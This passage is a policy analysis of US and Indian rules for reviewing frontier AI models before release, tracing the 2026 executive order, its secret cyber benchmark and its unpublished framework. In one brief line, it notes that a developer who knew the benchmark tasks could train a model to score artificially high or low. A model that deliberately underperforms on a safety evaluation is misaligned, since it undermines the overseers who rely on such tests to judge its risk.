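The head of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation told Fortune (2025) that by then agencies had already frozen their work under the old order. Export Compliance Daily reported in September 2025 that the regulatory agenda still listed the proposed rule among Commerce's planned final rules (*BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls*, 2025). An agenda entry does not commit the department to issuing a rule, and the order that this rule was meant to carry out was no longer in force.

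### India's two weeks of prior permission

The Indian rule was much stricter as written. On 1 March 2024 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent an advisory to internet platforms and other intermediaries, meaning companies that carry or host what others post. As quoted by NDTV, it required anyone offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, software or algorithms to Indian users to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India". They also had to add a label warning of the "possible and inherent fallibility or unreliability of the output generated", according to Rediff's *India Mandates AI Approval, Labeling*. With a general election weeks away, the advisory also told platforms to ensure that their systems did not permit bias or discrimination, or threaten the integrity of elections.

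The law firm JSA's *MeitY’s advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) links the advisory to an earlier one on deepfakes and to a row over Google's chatbot Gemini. When asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, Gemini had replied that some experts described his policies that way. The junior technology minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, had accused Google of breaking Indian law. The advisory had little to do with hacking or biological weapons.

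In *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, Sinha (2024) called the document a "rushed foray into AI regulation", and its wording supports that criticism. All generative models make mistakes, so "unreliable" could apply to any of them, including those already on sale. The permission clause set no threshold like the American 10²⁶ operations, no test for a model to pass, and no deadline for the government's answer.

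The advisory's legal force was also doubtful. The ministry relied on India's Information Technology Act and the rules under it, which protect platforms from liability for their users' content as long as they take reasonable care. Neither provides a power to license AI models. Chandrasekhar acknowledged that the advisory was not legally binding, but said it signalled where regulation was going. Yet the ministry asked for immediate compliance and a status report within 15 days, and warned of penalties. Companies could not safely ignore the advisory, because a court might later treat non-compliance as a lack of reasonable care.

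Founders and investors criticized the rule within days. Aravind Srinivas, head of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a bad move by India. Pratik Desai, whose company KissanAI makes AI tools for Indian farmers, said it was demotivating after four years of work. Martin Casado, a partner at Horowitz's firm, called it a travesty.

On 4 March Chandrasekhar replied on social media that only large platforms, not start-ups, would need permission. He presented the procedure as a kind of insurance for platforms, which consumers could otherwise sue. The exemption was a real concession, but it appeared only in his post, and the advisory did not distinguish companies by size. He also did not say what would happen to a start-up whose model reached users through a large platform.

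On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement and the status report but kept the label. Platforms could now offer an under-tested model as long as they warned users that its output might be wrong, for example in a pop-up asking for consent. *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) treats the reversal as evidence of an agile government. The ministry did act quickly, but it would have had less to reverse if it had consulted developers first.

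India has not required prior permission again since. The ministry's *India AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025 advised against a separate AI law for now and relied on existing laws and voluntary measures by companies. In February 2026 the government amended its internet rules to require labels on realistic AI-generated images, audio and video, and shortened the time platforms have to remove unlawful content. These duties apply to what a model produces once people are using it, and neither document requires developers to submit a model before launch.

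### How much competition had to do with it

There is little reason to think that the competitiveness objection was the main cause of the American repeal, though it was prominent. Developers had to answer questions within 30 days, but the rule gave the government no power to delay a launch, so it could slow them only by taking up staff time. Mehra conceded that no cost figures were readily available. Trump made his promise in December 2023, a month before Commerce sent out its survey, so he cannot have been responding to what reporting cost the companies.

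Some opponents may have feared that the order would lead to regulation, because a government that knows who is training which model is better placed to regulate them. Horowitz's complaint about thresholds makes most sense as an objection to that prospect. The fear is reasonable, but it is about a licensing system, which Biden's order did not create.

Party politics explains more of the revocation than the competitive argument does. Biden's order covered civil rights and consumer protection as well as dangerous models, and Republicans attacked it as a whole. Revoking it fulfilled a campaign promise and removed the reporting duty along with everything else. The administration objected to some parts less than others. CAISI's voluntary agreements survived, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble those in Biden's. Still, the two causes are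 hard to separate completely, because technology investors who made the competitive argument were also backing candidates.

The competitive argument was stronger in India. A company waiting for permission with no deadline loses time to foreign rivals, and a small company may run out of money first. But the advisory would have been hard to apply even without concerns about competition, because officials had no agreed way to decide which models needed permission or which should get it. If harm to small domestic developers had been the only problem, the ministry could have solved it by writing the minister's exemption for start-ups into a corrected text. Instead, it removed the permission requirement for everyone, including the large platforms it had originally wanted to reach. That is consistent with the rule being unworkable and legally weak as well as unpopular, although pressure from the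 large platforms could have produced the same result.

Neither government had asked its legislature for the power it used, so both rules could be issued and withdrawn quickly. Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on Biden's order in the White House, told TIME six months before the repeal that a federal law would make AI policy much more stable.

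## The US draft order of May 2026 and why it was not signed

By May 2026, sixteen months after revoking Biden's order, the Trump administration had drafted its own order for federal agencies to examine frontier models before release. It did so because of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the line of code containing it five million times without catching it.

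An attacker who knows of a flaw still needs an exploit, a working method of using it to crash a program or take over a machine. Epoch AI, a research group that gathered results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, called Mythos Preview a major advance in developing exploits. Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this skill was one of the company's main reasons for restricting the model. They worried most about its ability to build complete attacks. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, it linked several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to the partners in Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in free use, and discussed its abilities with US officials.

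### How Mythos changed the administration's position

Officials had known about Mythos since February, and by April they feared for critical infrastructure, according to a Politico report summarised in The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn*. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's classified networks, was soon using Mythos. White House officials also rejected Anthropic's plan to give the model to several dozen more organisations, citing security, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026).

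The government was thus already deciding who could use a commercial model, without a published rule. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, calls this a kind of ad hoc licensing for a single model. He points out that officials did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable and which OpenAI was giving to more partners.

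By early May the White House was considering a formal review system. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not be able to block them, according to New York Times reporting cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, went further on Fox Business on 6 May. He said models that could create vulnerabilities should reach the public after they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Goldman (2026), *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*. Hassett was describing a licence, since the FDA, the US drug regulator, must approve new drugs before they can be sold.

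His colleagues quickly backed away from the comparison. The same day, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). Kahn calls her statement a rebuke to Hassett.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI and crypto adviser until March, opposed any government approval requirement. He accepted that Mythos raised legitimate concerns, but said on his podcast that approvals were "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because developers were already keeping such models from the public. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Sacks also told Fox Business that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking skills within six months. That is a good reason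 to repair American systems quickly but a weaker reason to skip testing, since agencies could use the tests to decide what to repair.

The Daily Beast describes three camps in the administration. Sacks wanted the least regulation, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter control. Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred a voluntary arrangement, and the draft largely followed their position.

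### What the draft contained

Cai (2026) published the leaked draft on 22 May in Politico's *Read Trump's unsigned AI executive order*, and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reprints it in full. The draft was seven pages long, according to PPC Land (2026), and most of it concerned the security of computers in government and critical infrastructure. The Pentagon would have had 30 days to prioritise the defence of its systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal networks, would have had the same time to issue binding directives to other agencies. CISA would also have helped rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. The drafters evidently wanted more defenders to use models like Mythos.

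The draft would also have required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would coordinate the teams searching for flaws, confirm that the flaws were real, and decide which patches to prioritise. This was aimed at the bottleneck, the backlog of flaws that maintainers had yet to patch. But the draft provided no new money for repairs, and only required the White House budget office to check whether existing grant programmes could fund the detection of flaws.

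Giving this job to the Treasury puzzled people in the industry. CISA and NIST usually lead such work, and a source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) asked what expertise the Treasury had. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that the choice reflected Bessent's large role in the response to Mythos.

Section 3 of the draft, on frontier models, would have given agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and set a threshold above which a model became a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA would have decided whether a model qualified, after consulting other officials. Developers could have asked whether a model they were developing qualified, given the government early access to it, and helped officials choose the trusted partners who would use it before the public, but none of this would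 have been required.

The draft did not mention CAISI, the government's existing testing centre, and gave its parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role. Kahn cites Washington Post reporting that the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies had been fighting over who would control the testing. Görgen objects that intelligence agencies keep their evaluations secret and that their job is to protect the United States, not a model's users elsewhere. CAISI's experts, however, don't necessarily have access to the classified information that would help them judge a threat. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former official said that earlier testing had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, and that agencies now felt ready to examine a model by themselves.

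The draft's tests covered only hacking, which left biological weapons and loss of human control to CAISI's separate agreements. The draft did not specify what officials should do if they found a serious danger. Another section directed the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who used AI to break into computers, under existing hacking and fraud laws.

### Ninety days at most

Press accounts disagreed about how long the government would have a model. SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026) says developers would submit models "at least 90 days before their release", while CyberScoop describes a 90-day testing regime. Other reports mention 14 days, which industry officials had asked for instead, according to *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026). In the leaked text, developers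 could provide access "for a period of up to 90 days" before they planned to release the model to "other trusted partners", so 90 days was a maximum and there was no minimum.

Many reports also missed that the review period ended when trusted partners got the model, which could be well before the public did. A long review could therefore have delayed the defenders the order was meant to help. Many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April, but if the government had taken a full 90 days from Anthropic's first internal use on 24 February, they would have waited until 25 May. A developer could have avoided some of the delay by submitting an earlier version, but officials would then have tested a less finished model.

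The draft also included a disclaimer, later repeated in the signed order, that it did not create mandatory licensing. A developer could legally have offered ten days or none.

### From the briefing to the cancellation

Industry officials received a summary of the order on Tuesday 19 May, two days before the planned signing. White House officials had also briefed Sacks, who signalled that he could accept the draft, according to Washington Post reporting cited by The Decoder. On Wednesday the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony in the Oval Office the following afternoon.

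Sacks began objecting on Wednesday night. On Thursday morning he called Trump without telling White House staff or his own, according to an official who spoke to Cai and colleagues. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

Trump told reporters he had postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects ...". He said the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. The fullest version of his remarks, in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, also includes the sentence "I really thought that could have been a blocker." He did not say which provisions he wanted to change.

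No provision in the draft let the government stop a release, so the text gives little support to the word "blocker". Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but accept that it had drawbacks. A company that took part would release its models later than one that didn't, and officials who help choose the trusted partners can favour some firms over others. The White House had also shown with Mythos that it could restrict a model without a licensing law, so a developer might reasonably have doubted that it could refuse a voluntary review without consequences.

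### Who opposed the order and who supported it

The evidence is strongest for Sacks. A senior White House official and two other people told Cai and colleagues about his intervention, and Sacks did not respond to a request for comment. By their account, he told Trump that companies were already cooperating and that review would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. He also feared that the voluntary system might one day become mandatory. The sources were anonymous, and the official who described the call in most detail was clearly annoyed by it, but Sacks's public statements are consistent with their account.

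The Washington Post reported that last-minute calls from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks persuaded Trump not to sign. Musk, whose company xAI develops frontier models, said this was false. He wrote that he still did not know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign, as The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* reports. Meta also said that Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had spoken to the president only afterwards.

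Axios reports that all three men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Trump made his decision in the same period, so this timing does not show whether they spoke to him before or after he decided. Semafor reports that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks also appealed to officials at the National Economic Council and to the vice president's staff. Musk says he did not know what was in the order. If that is true, he could hardly have lobbied those officials against it either. Meta's denial, as reported, covers only the conversation with Trump.

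Other companies objected to the terms without opposing review itself. Three people told Cai and colleagues that industry officials had pushed for 14 days instead of 90. Axios reports another worry, that a company sharing a model with the US government might have to withhold it from allied governments that wanted to test it themselves. The White House reportedly made such a request about the UK institute that September.

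OpenAI supported the outlines of the order, and Kahn reports that Anthropic also favoured the voluntary system. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, had said a week earlier that the company wanted some version of its testing by CAISI to become "sort of a required thing at a national level". Both companies had submitted models for government testing since 2024, so a common system would have added relatively little to what they already did and might have brought in their rivals. A White House official claimed that all the companies had agreed to abide by the order.

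Some of Trump's supporters wanted much more. His former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 others signed a letter that week urging him to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a poll on 22 May in which 87 per cent of Republican voters favoured letting the government block models that threatened national security. A poll from an advocacy group is not neutral evidence, but the question's wording alone is unlikely to explain so large a majority.

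Trump may not have needed much persuading. One source told Axios that he "just hates regulation". Four people told Cai and colleagues that the delay was also partly because some chief executives could not attend at such short notice. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, so staying away was not necessarily a protest.

### Why Trump signed a revised order

Trump signed the revised order on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Wiles, Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had revived it. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that models were becoming more powerful and that it could not put off a framework forever. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks on the phone. Trump approved the order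 that night because he felt enough of the industry accepted a shorter, 30-day period. Bessent also wanted a decision because possible talks with China on a similar framework were on hold until the administration settled its own policy.

*White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls the signed text nearly identical to the leaked draft. In Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), a source credited Sacks with winning the shorter period, the voluntary framework and the limit to advanced models, and said that he and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the clause against licensing. But all of these except the shorter period were already in the draft that Trump declined to sign, so if Sacks won them, he did so before 21 May.

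Sacks called the move to 30 days a "game changer" because AI companies could now comply without delaying new models, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). The legal change was small, since a developer could already have offered 30 days under the earlier wording. The change matters more in practice, because officials are likely to ask for the maximum and a company may not want to refuse. The Mythos dates make his point plausible, since 30 days from first internal use would have ended on 26 March, almost two weeks before the announcement.

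### Policy by executive order

The draft cited only the president's general authority under the Constitution and the laws. It named no statute that would let him impose duties on AI developers, whereas Biden had used the Defense Production Act to do so. Such an order can direct agencies but can only invite companies to take part. This also weakens the grounds for Sacks's fear about future administrations, because a later president would need a statute to make the review compulsory. That president could still pressure companies informally without a new order.

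The phone calls mattered more because the process was rushed. When the Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule in 2024, it published the text and its cost estimates before deciding. In May 2026, companies had two days between the readout and the planned signing, and the public saw the text only after the cancellation. A short public consultation would have brought out the objection to 90 days and the questions about the Treasury and allied governments, and officials could have answered them in writing.

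Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that cancelling the order did not keep the government out of AI, because officials could still make case-by-case demands in private. The restrictions on Mythos support this, and they also show why signing the order would not have solved the problem. The draft expressly created no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a participating company could not have relied on it to challenge a leak of its secrets or an official who kept asking for more time. Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that stable rules will have to come from Congress.

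## Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, kept most of the May draft but cut the maximum review period from 90 days to 30. Section 3, which covers frontier models, gave agencies until 1 August to build a secret test of hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for early access. The White House has never published that framework. Public knowledge of it comes from the order, press reports based on unnamed sources, and a few facts from a lawsuit.

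### What section 3 provides

In the Federal Register text, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work. As in the draft, NIST has only a consulting role and CAISI does not appear.

The agencies' first task was to create a "classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that lets testers compare models by score. The agencies use this process to measure "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

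There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. Publishing it could help attackers, and a developer that knew the tasks could train a model to score artificially high or low.

The second task was to design the framework. As in the draft, a developer may ask whether a model is covered, give the government early access (now for up to 30 days) and help choose the trusted partners. While the government has access, it must follow "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property and use of the model. The order left those rules to be set out in the framework.

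The clause that disclaims licensing comes at the end of Section 3 and covers only how to read "this section". Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls against Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order.

### When the 30 days run

The order provides for government access before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is itself the first trusted partner. The Congressional Research Service describes the review period correctly, but many reports put it immediately before a model's public launch, as they had with the draft. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) does so, as does *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

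Suppose a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 15 October and to the public on 1 December. Under the order, the government's access could begin on 15 September and would end when the partners got the model. If the period ran up to the public launch instead, it would begin on 1 November, more than two weeks after the partners got the model.

The 30 days also do not limit the total delay to a launch, because the order sets no maximum on how long partners can have the model before the public does.

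### One model from first enquiry to launch

The developer of this imagined model starts by asking whether the model is covered, because the threshold is classified and the developer can't work out the answer itself. No rule requires it to ask, but industry executives have said that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards, according to Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a report for The Wall Street Journal.

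The agencies then run the benchmark. The order sets no deadline for this, and the time it takes does not count towards the 30 days. If the developer asks on 1 September and hears back on 30 September, it can either give the government 15 days with the model and keep its October date for the partners, or give the government the full 30 days and make the partners wait until 30 October.

The developer might dispute the designation, arguing, for instance, that its safeguards stop users from reaching the abilities the testers measured. The order does not settle whether safeguards count, and it has no procedure for resolving disputes. The NSA director need not give reasons or order a second test. The developer can still decline to hand over the model, since designation by itself creates no duty.

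If the developer goes ahead, officials get the model and can examine it as they see fit, because the order does not list what they should test. The reviewing agencies may also want the model for their own work. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The unpublished rules on use determine whether the NSA may use a model in its own operations during the review.

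Under the order, a high benchmark score makes a model covered, but no test result makes it unfit for release. If officials found that a model could break into well-defended networks and that its safeguards were easy to get around, they could ask for better safeguards or a later launch, but the developer could refuse. Officials would need authority under another law to stop the launch.

The developer might instead fix the problem on day 25 and submit a new version. The order does not specify whether a new version starts another 30 days, or who may extend the period if the testers have not finished. Because participation is voluntary throughout, the developer is formally free to give the model to its partners on 15 October regardless of the state of the tests, but it may decide to wait if it expects to need the government's goodwill for its next model.

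The developer and the government must also agree on the partners. The order contains no criteria for choosing them, no limit on their number and no way to settle a disagreement. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's response to the lawsuit. The government listed 28 messages to AI labs naming partners it had cleared for early access to a covered model. It had taken the names from confidential customer lists sent to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), part of the White House. This suggests that companies propose customers and officials approve them. The earliest message is from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished.

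The order does not require approval for the public launch. It gives no appeal to a developer that thinks officials have treated it unfairly, and section 5 rules out suing to enforce the order. Presidents routinely put such clauses in executive orders, so this one does not indicate special hostility to AI companies. A developer could still challenge a government action under another law. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that courts would immediately block a permit system without a plausible basis in statute. Legal challenges protect a company against a formal ban but are much less useful when officials telephone and ask it to wait.

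### What is known of the August framework

The most reliable facts about the framework come from the government's list of records, which includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026. The date supports a White House official's statement to Axios, reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, that the work was complete by the deadline.

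Nearly everything else reported about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about meetings at the White House on Tuesday 4 August. Officials there went through the document with staff from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Several news organisations gave similar accounts, which makes the main points credible, but they may have shared some sources.

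According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one (the developer does not release the weights) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Axios' sources said that the document did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Ramkumar's sources described a narrower category, closer to the order, that is limited to state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking as measured by benchmarks. The broader wording reported by Axios could let officials include a model because of its knowledge of biology, for instance, although the order authorises only a cyber test.

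"State-of-the-art" is also a relative standard, while the order calls for a threshold. A relative standard makes some sense because a new hacking tool adds the most danger when attackers have nothing as good. But a company six months behind could release a model as capable as one covered in the spring and not be covered, even if many of the flaws the model can find are still unpatched. Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and said Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might fall outside it.

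During the 30 days, the models would reportedly stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Axios adds that "employees would be limited from accessing models", but doesn't specify whose employees. The limit seems more likely to apply only to government employees, because the order lists protection against insider threats as a condition of the government's access. However, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) takes it to mean the developer's own staff. If that is correct, the framework would restrict internal use, which most review schemes don't cover, and a company could lose up to a month of work with its best model.

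Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes the tests more accurate, because later training can change what a model can do, but it also makes delay more likely. A company can fairly easily fit in a 30-day review while it is still working on a model, but if the model is finished, the company has to hold back its release until the review ends. Sacks's claim that companies could comply without delaying their products is therefore less convincing under the framework than under the order alone, which allows them to submit models still in development.

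Axios reports that various administration officials, rather than one office or agency, would carry out the review. 高 names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as joint leaders, and says the White House had put no single department in charge. The NSA still has a large role. Its deputy director said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). With several agencies involved, a developer may not know whose agreement would settle a dispute.

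The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. On 30 October the government formally refused to release it. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that officials have since published, amended or extended it, though an amendment could easily go unnoticed because outsiders have never seen the original.

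### The exemption for open-weight models

The framework excludes open-weight models and, according to Axios, states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported on 5 August that officials had told companies the framework might later include such models.

Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, may have influenced the decision. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Bessent and Lutnick the week officials finished the framework, and Nvidia staff took part in the meetings on 4 August, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. But neither Mitchell nor Axios reports that Huang asked for the exemption.

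Nolan objects that the framework seems to leave out the models that worry Washington most, the open releases from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Including open models would have done little to change that, because a voluntary American scheme cannot make a Chinese company submit anything. The exemption for open models matters more for American developers, who might agree to a review if asked.

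The exemption probably changes few outcomes in the short run. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, it was well behind the leading closed models at hacking, so an open model would have had to improve greatly to count as state-of-the-art. The exemption will matter more if an American open model reaches that level. Its developer could then publish the weights without any review under the framework, and no one could withdraw them afterward.

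The commercial effect is uncertain. Avoiding a review that could delay them may help open developers catch up, but some told Fortune that customers might come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights were also unsure whether they could volunteer a model for review.

### Why the White House withheld the framework

The White House has given little public explanation for keeping the framework private. It declined to comment to Axios and did not respond when Semafor asked for the reasons. Mitchell reports that defenders of the decision argue that publication could harm national security and that the document will keep changing as the technology develops. The second argument is weak, because agencies can publish a rule and revise it later. Officials told companies they would hold a public event to promote the framework, which suggests they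 wanted credit for it even though they kept the text private.

The official who confirmed the framework's completion told Axios that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", apparently referring to documents like the framework. The official did not claim that the framework was secret.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group also asked who was taking part and what legal authority the government relied on. Another part of the request concerned GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the order required by 2 July and that the administration announced on 14 July.

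The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce the key documents. It withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, and said it could not release even parts of them.

The government claimed three exemptions for the framework itself, according to Bot Mutiny. The first protects information properly classified for national security. The second relies on a 2015 law about sharing cybersecurity information, and the third covers internal deliberations and legal advice. The government said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

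This claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Perhaps the official was speaking imprecisely, or the government classified the document later. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), filed before the refusal, argues that the order calls for secrecy only for the benchmark and that officials had already disclosed the framework to private companies. Both arguments have some merit, but the order does not require publication. The framework may contain a few details that would help a thief, such as how officials store the models, but it is less plausible that all seven pages contain them. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed.

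The government pointed to only one record on the legal authority behind the framework and GOLD EAGLE, which it also withheld. The record is a draft of the executive order dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled signing, with discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Allen argues that the framework has no legal authority. A truly voluntary arrangement needs little legal authority, since officials may generally accept help that a company offers. The lack of authority becomes a serious problem only if companies cannot safely decline.

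### Objections to the secrecy

The secrecy makes planning harder, especially for companies that officials did not invite. Semafor reports concern in the industry that these companies may not volunteer for a review they know little about. A small developer does not know how secure its systems must be, how officials will handle its model, or when its next model might qualify. Many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework for now, which limits the burden. But they need to know the rules before they reach the frontier, and investors need to know them even earlier.

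Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the deadline. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports a coalition's argument that this entrenches the biggest labs while everyone else works without access to the text. Consulting the three companies was reasonable, since they build the models that officials most want to test and know what a practical review involves. But no small developer, customer or independent researcher could comment on what they proposed. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether the companies' suggestions made the review more accurate or just more convenient for them.

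The coalition, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to Trump on 9 September. Its members ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of the framework, but asked for its standards, requirements, structure and operating details. They also noted that Congress was trying to write rules for frontier models without seeing the rules already in use. Protect Democracy made a similar point about California, where legislators faced votes on AI standards at the end of their session.

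Secrecy also makes mistakes and favouritism harder to detect. Trusted partners may get better defensive tools and months of practice with a model before their competitors. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes a place in the programme as one of the most sought-after tickets in corporate America. The government has withheld the partners' names as confidential commercial information, so a bank that officials turn down cannot compare itself with those they accepted. Axios found it unclear whether foreign governments could qualify.

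Outsiders have also had less information about the tests themselves. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites unnamed sources who said CAISI was told in June to stop publishing its findings while the administration implemented the order.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, told Mitchell that he saw possible reasons to classify the benchmark but no good reason to hide how the programme works. An attacker would learn very little about how to break into a computer from the time limits, the handling of disputes or the criteria for partners.

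### Proposals for improving the order

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director control both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it. If the benchmark has a technical fault, no independent expert is placed to catch it. The federation proposes that outside assessors check the evaluations, while agencies keep the final decision. It suggests federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers.

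This would probably improve the tests. The centres are less independent of the government, though, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds much of their work. They could more easily spot a badly designed task than resist political pressure to favour a company. The federation accepts that the extra step would take time and money. The order sets no deadline for designation and would need to add one, or the outside check could prolong that stage.

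The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners that are based on what an organisation does. A company that runs a power grid or maintains widely used software could then see why it qualified, and a rejected applicant could point to the criterion it believed it met. Officials could publish the criteria without naming the partners, which would partly address their concern about confidential customer lists.

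De Mooy proposes keeping the detailed designation tests classified and adding a public screen, based on computing power or broad abilities, so that developers know whether they are under review. Developers with models above the screen would expect a classified test, while others could plan their launches without asking. Officials would have to update the screen often and set it low enough to catch most dangerous models, so some harmless ones would be tested unnecessarily. That drawback seems small compared with the benefit of knowing in advance.

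Neither proposal deals with what happens after a bad result. De Mooy's earlier suggestions of a fixed maximum period, a closed list of outcomes and written reasons would solve most of the problems in the imagined model's case. The president could add all three by amending the order. A right to challenge a decision in court would be more secure in a statute than in an order, which the next president could revoke.

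## Three models held back in June 2026

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models that customers were already using, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies at the administration's request. The administration did not use the order's framework for early access in either case, because officials did not finish it until the end of July.

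### The launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

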